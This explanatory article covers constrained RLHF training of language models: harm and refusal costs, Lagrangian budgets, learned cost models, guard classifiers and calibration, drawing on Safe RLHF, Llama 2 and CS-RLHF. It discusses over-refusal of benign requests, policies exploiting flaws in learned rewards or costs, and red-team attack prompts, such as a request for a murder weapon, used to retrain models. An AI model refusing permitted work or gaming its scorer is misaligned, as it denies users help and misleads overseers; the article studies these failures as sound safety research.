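# Learned estimates of output costs in constrained training of language models

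## What an output cost is and how training uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into a usable assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, the language model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Then a second network, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons which of two answers they tend to prefer. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

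Constrained training gives each answer an output cost as well as a reward for usefulness. The cost is a number that measures how bad the answer is in one respect, such as harm or needless refusal. The trainers set a budget, the highest average cost they will accept, and look for the most useful model that stays within it. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

### One request and three answers

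*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, discusses a request for the battery, wiring and current that will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. A fireworks technician might ask this, but so might someone building a bomb. The policy can give the full calculation, point to professional safety standards without giving the figures, or decline. OpenAI's o3 model gave the full calculation when the request was worded neutrally and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same facts. GPT-5, whose training included all three kinds of answer, withheld the figures and offered standards and a checklist for vendors.

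The full calculation is the most useful answer for the person asking but also the most dangerous, while the refusal is the least useful and the safest. Anyone choosing the "better" answer must therefore weigh both usefulness and safety. In *Safe RLHF*, which brought cost constraints into RLHF, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

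Refusing can also be the bad outcome, for example when the person asking runs a licensed display. Researchers call this over-refusal, and trainers can give it its own cost and budget. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images, counting harm only on harmful requests and refusal only on benign ones.

### The true cost, the label and the score

The true cost of an answer is the one the trainers care about, but nobody can observe it directly. For requests like the one about ignition, Yuan and colleagues define it by whether the answer makes a harmful act materially easier. A human label is one person's judgment under written guidelines. For example, Dai and colleagues' annotators marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A proxy cost is the number that a learned model, the scorer, gives the answer during training.

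The true cost, the annotator's label and the scorer's estimate can all differ for a single answer. Suppose the full calculation contains a mistake and the circuit it describes would never fire, so the true cost is small. A conscientious annotator who knows no electronics still labels the answer harmful. A polite safety warning in the first line lowers the scorer's estimate to 0.3, and the training algorithm receives only that estimate. Han therefore measures results with a separate reference judge, a language model that is never used to reward the policy, and checks the findings against a human audit.

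The arithmetic of training is the same whether the scorer is a cost model, a guard classifier or a judge model. A cost model learns from people's comparisons of which answer is more harmful and returns a number on an open-ended scale. A guard classifier is a ready-made model that labels prompts or answers safe or unsafe. A judge model receives the answer together with a stated question. Han's judge model, for instance, returns the probability that an answer gives substantive, actionable help with a harmful request.

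### The budget and the multiplier

Write R(x, y) for the reward of output y to prompt x, C(x, y) for its proxy cost, and d for the budget. The constrained problem is:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Here E stands for the average over prompts and over the outputs the policy writes. If the cost is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other, the average cost is the rate of harm, and a budget of 0.10 allows one harmful output in ten. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prefer yes/no costs because trainers can then state the limit as a rate of behaviour.

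To solve the problem, trainers usually turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = E[R(x, y)] − λ(E[C(x, y)] − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the policy π to make L large and the multiplier λ to make it small. While λ stands still, each output in effect earns R − λC. Some invented scores for the three answers to the ignition request show what the price does:

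| Answer | Reward | Harm cost | R − λC at λ = 0 | at λ = 0.5 | at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −3.90 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With no penalty, the full calculation scores highest. General guidance scores higher than the calculation once the multiplier λ passes about 0.43, and a refusal scores higher than both above λ = 5. Training therefore produces harmful answers if λ is too low and useless answers if it is too high, and nobody knows the right value beforehand.

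So the algorithm finds it during training. After each step it takes the average cost ĉ of a batch of outputs and applies the rule

λ ← λ + η(ĉ − d)

where η is a step size, and λ goes back to zero if the rule would make it negative. Han uses a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.5. If the measured cost is 0.20, the multiplier rises by 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.05. Should the cost stay at 0.20, nine such steps bring λ from 0 to 0.45, past the point where general guidance beats the full calculation. The policy shifts towards general guidance, and the measured cost drops to, say, 0.06. Now each step changes λ by 0.5 × (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.02. It falls to 0.43 and then to 0.41, where the full calculation is again slightly ahead. The multiplier can come to rest where measured cost equals the budget, or at zero if the policy meets the budget without any penalty.

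The rule is ordinary gradient descent, because the derivative of L with respect to λ is d − E[C]. It requires a budget that some policy can meet. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states this as a formal assumption, the Slater condition: at least one policy must have an expected cost strictly below the budget. If no policy can meet the budget, the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches the ceiling the trainers have set, which is 10 in Han's runs. Han smooths the measured cost with a moving average, as do Dai and colleagues, who also update the logarithm of λ to keep λ above zero.

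A simpler scheme would keep the weight on the cost fixed. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, gave smaller gains than the moving multiplier when GPT-4 judged the answers. A fixed weight also doesn't let trainers set the resulting rate of harm. Yuan and colleagues avoid weights. GPT-5's training multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a severe violation received zero reward however helpful it was. This reward is sensible, but it contains no budget, so trainers cannot use it to target a particular rate of harm.

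### A limit on the average and a limit on every output

Dai and colleagues use a cost scale on which zero marks the border between safe and unsafe outputs. Their first formulation of the problem required C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every output the policy might write. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, because it works from samples and improves an average, so they limited the average cost instead. The average cost has the same form as the average reward, which lets the Lagrangian method handle both together. Trainers who want harmful outputs to be rarer can lower the limit, and Dai and colleagues set it at −3 rather than 0 in their second and third rounds.

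When a constraint applies only to the average cost, very safe outputs can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. For example, if a policy answers two prompts at costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, which is within a budget of 0, but the second answer is still unsafe. The paper calls such a policy "expected safe" and reserves "critically safe" for a policy whose every output has a cost of 0 or less.

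Peng and colleagues also tested this difference, starting from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its outputs were unsafe. Predictably, training against the average did not make the model safer, since it already satisfied the constraint. When they replaced C with max(C, 0), so that a very safe answer could no longer offset a dangerous one, the number of unsafe outputs fell. This method still trains on samples, and they consider searching for a critically safe policy extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

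When every cost is 0 or 1, no negative costs can offset the harmful outputs, but the average still doesn't show which requests get harmful answers. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 requests are about explosives. A policy that gives harmful answers to all 100 and to none of the others exactly meets a budget of 0.10. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly notes that a budget on a robot's expected cost guarantees nothing about any single run.

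### How the policy changes

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two widely used algorithms for training the policy to earn a higher reward. One of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. The difference between the actual and predicted reward, called the advantage, determines whether an output becomes more or less probable. PPO also clips each update to discourage large changes to the policy. The value model is often about as large as the policy, so PPO needs a lot of memory.

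*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value model. The policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 4 in Han's runs. The advantage of an output is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Both algorithms usually include a KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from that of a reference model, typically the policy before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because a learned reward is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from the reference may exploit the reward's flaws. The same caution applies to a learned cost. PPO implementations generally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO includes it directly in the training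 loss.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a budget ineffective. Han's reward on harmful requests is 1 minus the harm score p, so with the penalty it becomes 1 − (1 + λ)p, where λ is the multiplier. Take two outputs with harm scores of 0.2 and 0.4. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.6 at λ = 0, and 0.2 and −0.6 at λ = 3. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the multiplier has no effect. In Han's runs with this setup, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and harm on held-out prompts was 10.2%, against 8.9% with no budget. Girgis and colleagues standardise reward and cost separately and apply the multiplier afterwards, which preserves its effect. Han's other remedy is to leave out the division.

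### Ranking and level

When a scorer learns from comparisons, the usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If two outputs to the same prompt have harm scores a and b, the probability that a person picks the first as more harmful is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore determine the order of outputs and the gaps between their scores, but Liu and colleagues note that they don't determine a natural zero. A budget on such a score has no meaning until something else sets the zero point, and Dai and colleagues use safe/unsafe labels to do this.

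The same split between order and absolute size runs through all kinds of scorer. Ranking is how well a scorer puts outputs in order from less to more costly. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one: 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Level is how close the scorer's average comes to the real rate of the event. The scorer's average minus the rate that reference labels give on the same outputs is its mean bias. Three invented scorers on five outputs:

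| Output | Reference label | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (harmful) | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| **Average** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

B is A with 0.16 added to every value. It ranks the outputs perfectly but has a mean bias of +0.16. C has the correct mean but gives every output the same value. If these were five answers to one prompt, GRPO would get the same training signal from A and B and none from C. The multiplier depends only on the average, so A and C would affect it in the same way.

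Calibration requires more than a correct level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines it for a model's confidence in its answers. Applied to costs, it means that 70% of the outputs with a score of 0.7 should be harmful. Expected calibration error groups outputs into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its actual rate of harm, weighted by bin size. The result depends on the choice of bins. Scorer A has an error of 0 if all five outputs share one bin and 0.12 if each has its own.

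*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a paper on medical risk, calls a correct level "mean calibration" and gives an example of what goes wrong without it. Two British models of heart disease had almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, the first selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the second selected 206. Similarly, in tests by *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard classifiers Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe text, but their probabilities were less trustworthy than those of a lesser-known rival. Han's judge model gave benign requests a mean refusal score of 0.18 when the labelled rate was 0.02. With a budget of 0.10, that error raises the multiplier even though the policy hardly ever refuses.

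## Cost models trained on human comparisons

A person comparing two answers can say that one setting out a dangerous method in full is worse than one that only hints at it, while a yes/no safety label gives both the same value. Data from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, suggest that such ties are common. Meta's annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and also labeled each as safe or unsafe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety pairs and both were unsafe in 35%, so the labels differed in only 18%.

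The best argument for learning costs from comparisons is that the policy can improve even when every sampled answer is harmful. If GRPO samples four answers to a prompt and each has a harm cost of 1, the cost doesn't distinguish between them. A cost model that has learned degrees of harm can give the least dangerous answer the lowest cost, so the policy can still improve.

A model trained on comparisons can reliably pick the safer of two answers when the difference is large, but it does little better than chance when they are almost equally safe. Meta's annotators chose the better answer in each pair and recorded how strongly they preferred it. The safety reward model trained on these comparisons agreed with the annotator on 94.3% of pairs where one answer was "significantly better". Where the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure, it agreed on 55.3%, compared with the 50% expected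 from guessing.

### Separate judgments of harm and help

For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues collected both labels and comparisons. Annotators first checked a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, self-harm, terrorism and animal abuse. They then ranked several answers to the same question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness.

Annotators agreed more with each other and with the researchers when they gave separate rankings instead of a single overall preference. The researchers checked a tenth of the work and agreed with at least 90% of it, compared with less than 80% for single preferences. The 90% figure is partly due to selection. A data firm tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answer keys at least 90% of the time, and the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with 90% of the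 sample. The figure therefore shows that annotators could learn the researchers' standard, but not that other people would share it.

Much of this work takes its labels from the dataset published in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The larger of its two releases has 333,963 safety annotations on 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons each for harmlessness and helpfulness. Many of the questions come from a collection that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. On average, about three people judged each pair, and they agreed on 81.7% of safety labels but only 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons. Chance would produce about 50% agreement on either task.

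The safety labels were more consistent than the comparisons, although people are supposed to find it easier to compare two things than to grade either one. The annotation rules may explain this. Annotators saw the safety labels before they ranked the answers, and they had to place every harmless answer above every harmful one, which made pairs with one of each easy to rank. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from pairs in which both answers had the same label, the only pairs where a comparison adds information to the labels.

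### The loss and its zero point

The cost model learns from labels and comparisons together. For a pair of answers, let C₁ be the cost of the more harmful one and C₂ the cost of the other. Let s₁ and s₂ be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for an answer labelled harmless. Dai and colleagues minimise the average over pairs of

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model again, and it shrinks as the more harmful answer's lead in cost grows. The other two terms shrink as harmful answers move above zero and harmless ones below it.

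The label terms can also be read as comparisons. Dai and colleagues imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a cost of zero. Labeling an answer unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the border answer, which has probability σ(C − 0) = σ(C) under the Bradley–Terry model. For a safe answer the probability is σ(−C). Nobody has to write the border answer, because each label already gives the result of a comparison with it.

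Here are three possible pairs of costs for one harmful and one harmless answer:

| Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Comparison term | Label terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| 11.00 | 10.50 | 0.47 | 10.50 | 10.97 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 1.63 |

The gap is 0.5 in every row, so the comparison term is the same for all of them. The label terms favour the last row, where the costs lie on either side of zero. If both answers are harmless, the label terms push both costs down, but the comparison term still pushes one up, an effect that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises.

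The zero point makes the budget interpretable. If the model's probabilities are right, an answer with a cost of 0 has an even chance of a harmful label, and an answer with a cost of −3 has a chance of about 5%. But a budget on the average cost does not limit the rate of harm. The average is −3 both when every answer costs −3 and when half cost −10 and half cost +4, but about 5% of answers are harmful in the first case and about 49% in the second.

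Real scores spread this widely. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) used Safe RLHF's scoring method to evaluate models on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, with five answers to each. The model they judged best met a limit of 0 with an average cost of −0.58, but the spread around that average was 16.70, so many of its answers almost certainly scored above zero.

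### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model from 2023. In each round, the current policy generated three to six answers per prompt, and annotators judged them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and a new cost model, both as large as the policy, before constrained training with PPO.

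Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked the latest policy and added the prompts that had worked. In one attack, they asked for the ideal murder weapon. The first-round policy's response began with a refusal but discussed knives and guns while explaining it. After the third round, the policy's refusal named no weapons.

The researchers measured the cost models' accuracy on held-out judgments. They trained the unified model on data from all three rounds and used it only to measure results.

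| Cost model | More harmful of two answers | Safe or unsafe | Budget in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% | 0 |
| Round 2 | 76.1% | 84.5% | −3 |
| Round 3 | 74.2% | 85.9% | −3 |
| Unified | 70.4% | 85.8% | not used |

Accuracy on the safety label fell by about ten points after the first round. The prompts written to defeat the policy may explain the drop, since they tend to produce answers that mix refusal and help.

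Human judges labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final policy, Beaver-v3. In direct comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

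People judged the answers, so the policy could not have produced these results merely by exploiting errors in the cost model. However, the improvement has several possible causes, because each round included new annotations as well as constrained training, and the second and third also added new attack prompts. The study covers only single questions and answers, and it gives no separate rate of over-refusal on harmless requests.

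### What the comparisons add

Two tests replaced the cost model and kept the rest of the method. Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and the policy's harmlessness improved much less. Ji and colleagues trained 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used either their highest probability or their mean. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy with Alpaca-7B:

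| Source of the cost | Wins for helpfulness | Wins for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on comparisons and labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Highest of 14 probabilities | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Mean of 14 probabilities | 69.4% | 59.1% |

The mean performs badly because it can penalize a policy more for a mildly harmful answer than for a seriously harmful one. An answer that explains how to poison a dog might score 0.95 for animal abuse and 0 in every other category, which gives it a mean cost of 0.07. A crude joke that scores 0.5 in three categories and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 0.11. Ji and colleagues note that the number of categories an answer falls into is a poor measure of how harmful it is. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but the resulting policy still lost to the one trained with comparisons by 18 points on harmlessness.

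This is good evidence that degrees of harm help, although it comes from one research group, one base model and classifiers of 2023.

The opposite change keeps the comparisons and removes the label terms. Without the label terms, nothing fixes the zero point of the cost scale, so the multiplier has no meaningful budget to respond to. Dai and colleagues conclude that the method then becomes training with a fixed weight on the cost. They base this on the structure of the algorithm and on their weaker results at fixed weights. Trainers could still set the zero point another way, such as by labelling a sample of outputs after training the cost model.

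### A safety score as a gate

Meta trained a safety reward model on comparisons for *Llama 2* but used it without a budget or a multiplier. The model gives safer answers higher scores, and a second reward model scores helpfulness. A rule decides which score the policy receives:

- If the prompt carries a tag for likely harm, or if the answer's safety score is below a threshold, the reward is the safety score.
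- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

The request about igniting a pyrotechnic charge shows how such a gate works. The scores below are invented, as is the threshold of 0.2:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward without a tag | Reward with a tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

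Without a tag, the gate blocks the full calculation and general guidance is chosen. Adding a tag means helpfulness no longer counts, so refusal is chosen instead. This could plausibly cause over-refusal if the tags are too broad.

A gate applies to each answer separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't make up for a dangerous answer to another, as it can under a limit on average harm. But trainers can't use a gate to set a particular rate of harm. They can only move the threshold and measure the resulting rate.

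Like a budget, the threshold depends on the level of the scores. If every safety score in the table rose by 0.15, their order would stay the same, but the full calculation would pass the gate and receive 0.9. Meta collected new comparisons every week from its latest models because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on.

Meta also changed the comparison loss to −log σ(gap − m), where the gap is the preferred answer's lead in score and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. With a margin of 1, a lead of 1 gives the same loss as a tie would without a margin. Training therefore tends to push the scores of clearly different answers further apart.

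### Heavy tails and the dead zone

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) use a similar offset in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* to correct what they see as a basic fault in costs learned from human comparisons. They accept comparisons as a source of costs, but argue that the Bradley–Terry loss gets the average cost wrong when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest.

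A distribution of costs is heavy-tailed if it includes rare, extreme values. According to Li and colleagues, Bradley–Terry training tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, so it underestimates the average cost. For example, suppose a robot makes ten runs. Nine cost 10 each, and the tenth costs 150 because the robot hits an obstacle and gets stuck among others. The average is 24, which exceeds a budget of 20. A cost model that assigns the bad run only 60 still ranks the runs correctly, but its average is 15, so the policy appears safe.

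Their remedy, the dead zone, changes the label term for unsafe runs from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), with δ above zero. The original term is fairly small once an unsafe run's cost is somewhat positive, whereas the new term is small only when the cost is well above δ. For an unsafe run with a cost of 0.5, the original term raises the cost with a gradient of size 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the new term with δ = 1. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the new term gives every unsafe run a higher cost at every later step. The proof covers only the label term, and it does not show that costs rise by the right amount, which depends on δ. So during policy training the method adjusts δ on small batches of newly labelled runs, to bring the predicted share of unsafe runs closer to the labelled share.

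In three simulated navigation tasks, where the researchers knew the true cost, policies trained on the ordinary Bradley–Terry cost all broke the budget:

| Task | Budget | True cost, Bradley–Terry | True cost, dead zone | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 85% | 87% |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 84% | 86% |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 82% | 80% |

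In the Button task, the Bradley–Terry cost model was slightly more accurate than the alternative. Its policy kept the learned cost within the limit, but the true cost exceeded the limit by about 11. Checking only the cost model's accuracy would not have revealed the violation.

The size of the effect varies by task. With the ordinary cost model, the policy stayed within its budget in one walking task and exceeded a budget of 5 by less than 1 in two others. The size of δ also matters. In the Goal task, a δ of 0.1 left the true cost at 27.5, while a δ of 2 lowered it to 16.5 and made the policy more cautious than necessary.

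It is unclear how far this applies to language models. A robot's cost adds up over many steps, so one collision can lead to others, but Safe RLHF gives a single cost to a whole answer. The argument seems more relevant to language models that carry out long tasks. If the cost is always 0 or 1, its distribution has no long tail to miss, although the estimated rate of 1s can still be wrong.

Human annotators also disagree, which could remove the dead-zone model's advantage. In the main runs of the robot and driving tests, a program produced error-free comparisons from the true costs. When Li and colleagues flipped 30% of the preference labels in the Goal task, the dead-zone model's distribution was slightly further from the true one than the ordinary model's. Two annotators would reach the 60.9% agreement in BeaverTails if each independently gave the wrong answer about 27% of the time. This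 is a crude model of disagreement, but it puts the noise in real harmlessness comparisons close to the 30% at which the advantage disappeared.

Li and colleagues did run one small test on text, in which they trained Llama-3.2-1B on Safe RLHF's human data and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The dead-zone version won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and did marginally better on helpfulness. The average costs were almost equal, at −3.03 and −2.97. The method may well help with text, but this test can't confirm the explanation about heavy tails, because nobody knows the true costs of the answers.

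### Later use of the Beaver models and data

Researchers still use the released Beaver cost models in 2026, mostly for evaluation. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) scores its policies with the unified reward and cost models and adds GPT-5.1 as a separate judge. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) uses the Beaver models as its main automated judge, partly because they are open and cheap to run.

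Papers that reuse the data are easier to find than papers that reuse the models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* trains its own cost model on BeaverTails with the plain comparison loss, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also trains its own, without some of Safe RLHF's extra loss terms. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a very small language model, on a 10,000-example Safe RLHF dataset. It is unknown how many other projects rely on the released cost model.

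An old cost model is convenient for comparing policies, but newer policies write answers unlike the ones it was trained on. The cost models in Safe RLHF's three rounds were trained on inputs of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* allows answers of up to 2,048 tokens. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* did check its judge against human annotations of 100 responses and found close agreement. With a sample that small, a measured accuracy of 86% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

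## Classifiers trained on safe and unsafe labels

Safe RLHF's cost models need safety labels to set their zero point, so trainers could drop the comparisons and learn from the labels alone. The best reason to do so is that a budget usually limits the rate of harmful outputs, which a classifier can estimate by giving each output a probability of being harmful. For example, three outputs with probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.20 have an average cost of 0.10, which exactly meets a budget of 0.10.

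Training on labels leads naturally to such probabilities. Let t be 1 for an unsafe label and 0 for a safe one, and let c be the classifier's output, between 0 and 1. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, is

−t log c − (1 − t) log(1 − c)

Suppose people label 30% of a certain kind of answer unsafe. The average loss on those answers is lowest when the classifier outputs c = 0.3, so training teaches it that rate, which it couldn't learn from a comparison loss alone.

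However, the classifier learns the rate of unsafe answers in its training data, which can differ from the rate in the policy's outputs. If half the training examples are unsafe, the classifier assigns a 0.5 probability of harm to an answer whose wording is equally common in safe and unsafe examples, when the correct probability would be 0.05 for a policy that produces harmful outputs only 5% of the time.

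### From a guard's label to a cost

Most guard classifiers are language models that developers fine-tune on labelled prompts and answers to write a verdict. Meta's Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", and lists the categories of harm after "unsafe". WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also detects refusals, which trainers could use to assign a cost to refusing benign prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", and trainers must decide whether it counts as harm before they can calculate a harm rate.

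The simplest cost is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", but it can't rank answers that have the same label. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) found that turning a judge model's probability into a yes/no label weakened training.

Trainers can recover a probability because the guard assigns one to every possible next word before it writes its verdict. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, uses

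p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

as a reward, and one minus this number can serve as a cost. If "safe" has a probability of 0.60 and "unsafe" 0.20, the reward is 0.75 and the cost 0.25. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which puts upper bounds on the risk of a model's outputs, defines risk as one minus the probability of "safe", which would be 0.40 here. The formulas agree only if the guard puts all its probability on the two words.

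These probabilities are often too extreme. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an expected calibration error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for its own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard tests which label better explains the text instead of predicting a label from the text.

Overconfidence is a particular problem once a policy is mostly safe, because most verdicts are "safe". Suppose a guard assigns a cost of 0.01 to 95 answers and 0.99 to five. The average cost is 0.059, which is within a limit of 0.10. If eight of the 95 and four of the five are actually harmful, the real rate of harm is 0.12, which is above the limit.

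*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to directly predict the rate at which an unfinished answer will turn out unsafe. The method samples several continuations of the answer and uses the unsafe share as the training target. If six of 20 continuations are unsafe, the target is 0.30. The purpose is to stop risky answers early, but a budget also limits an expected rate of harm. The targets can only be as good as the safety labels on the finished continuations.

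### The CS-RLHF cost model

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, first posted in October 2025, makes the fullest case for replacing comparisons with labels. Its method, CS-RLHF, uses a classifier built from Llama-2-7B-chat by retraining the last six layers and adding one that returns a number between 0 and 1. The researchers used 2,500 labelled prompt–answer pairs from a collection of about 3,680, most of which a human expert wrote. The collection includes many jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards.

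An answer is labelled unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user intends. The paper's example is a question about how people hack servers, which could come from an attacker or from someone defending a server. The full ignition calculation would also be labelled unsafe, even if a licensed fireworks technician asked for it.

This rule spares annotators from guessing at intent, so it should make labels more consistent. It also makes the cost cover a much wider range of answers. One test prompt asked how citizens in a dystopian novel could smuggle information past surveillance, and the answer suggested secret codes, encrypted messages and private networks. The human label was "unsafe", and the classifier gave the answer a score of 0.994. A budget on this cost would restrict a good deal of ordinary help with fiction. The annotation guidelines also conflict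 with this rule, since they count educational content as safe when it is "benign in intent".

It isn't clear that the policy training uses the scores as a rate. The listed limits on average cost are −0.4 and −0.5, but numbers between 0 and 1 can't average below 0, so under the paper's formula the penalty would never switch off. Safe RLHF writes the limit with the opposite sign. If the paper follows that convention, the limits are 0.4 and 0.5, which are far looser than one harmful output in ten.

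### Keywords and human agreement

The main complaint in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words even when an answer is harmless. It gives these examples, all of which people labelled safe:

| Answer | Safe RLHF cost model | CS-RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| You can't pick a lock without a lockpick, so call a locksmith | 0.80 | 0.005 |
| Refusal to explain social engineering | 0.70 | 0.35 |
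| How deepfakes are made and detected | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| How forensic laboratories detect poison | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Selected examples can't show how common the error is. The refusal also presents a difficulty for CS-RLHF. Its score of 0.35 counts as safe with a cut-off of 0.5, but a policy that always gave such refusals would have an average cost of 0.35, well over a budget of 0.10.

In a larger test, two policies answered 1,000 prompts, both cost models scored the answers, and people checked the ones that each cost model passed as safe:

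| Policy | Cost model | Passed as safe | Safe according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |

Across both policies, people agreed with about 92% of the CS-RLHF cost model's "safe" verdicts. Safe RLHF's cost model had slightly higher precision, which is this share of "safe" verdicts that are right. Precision also depends on how many answers are safe to begin with. Between 842 and 944 of the CS-RLHF policy's answers were safe, depending on how people would judge the 102 that its cost model rejected. Calling every answer safe would therefore have been right 84% to 94% of the time, so the cost model's 93.8% precision on these answers is weak evidence that it can catch harm.

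The cost models differed mainly in how many safe answers they rejected. People judged at least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers safe, but Safe RLHF's own cost model classified only 86 of them as safe. This implied a harm rate of 91% when the true rate was at most 29%, an error that would make a budget useless.

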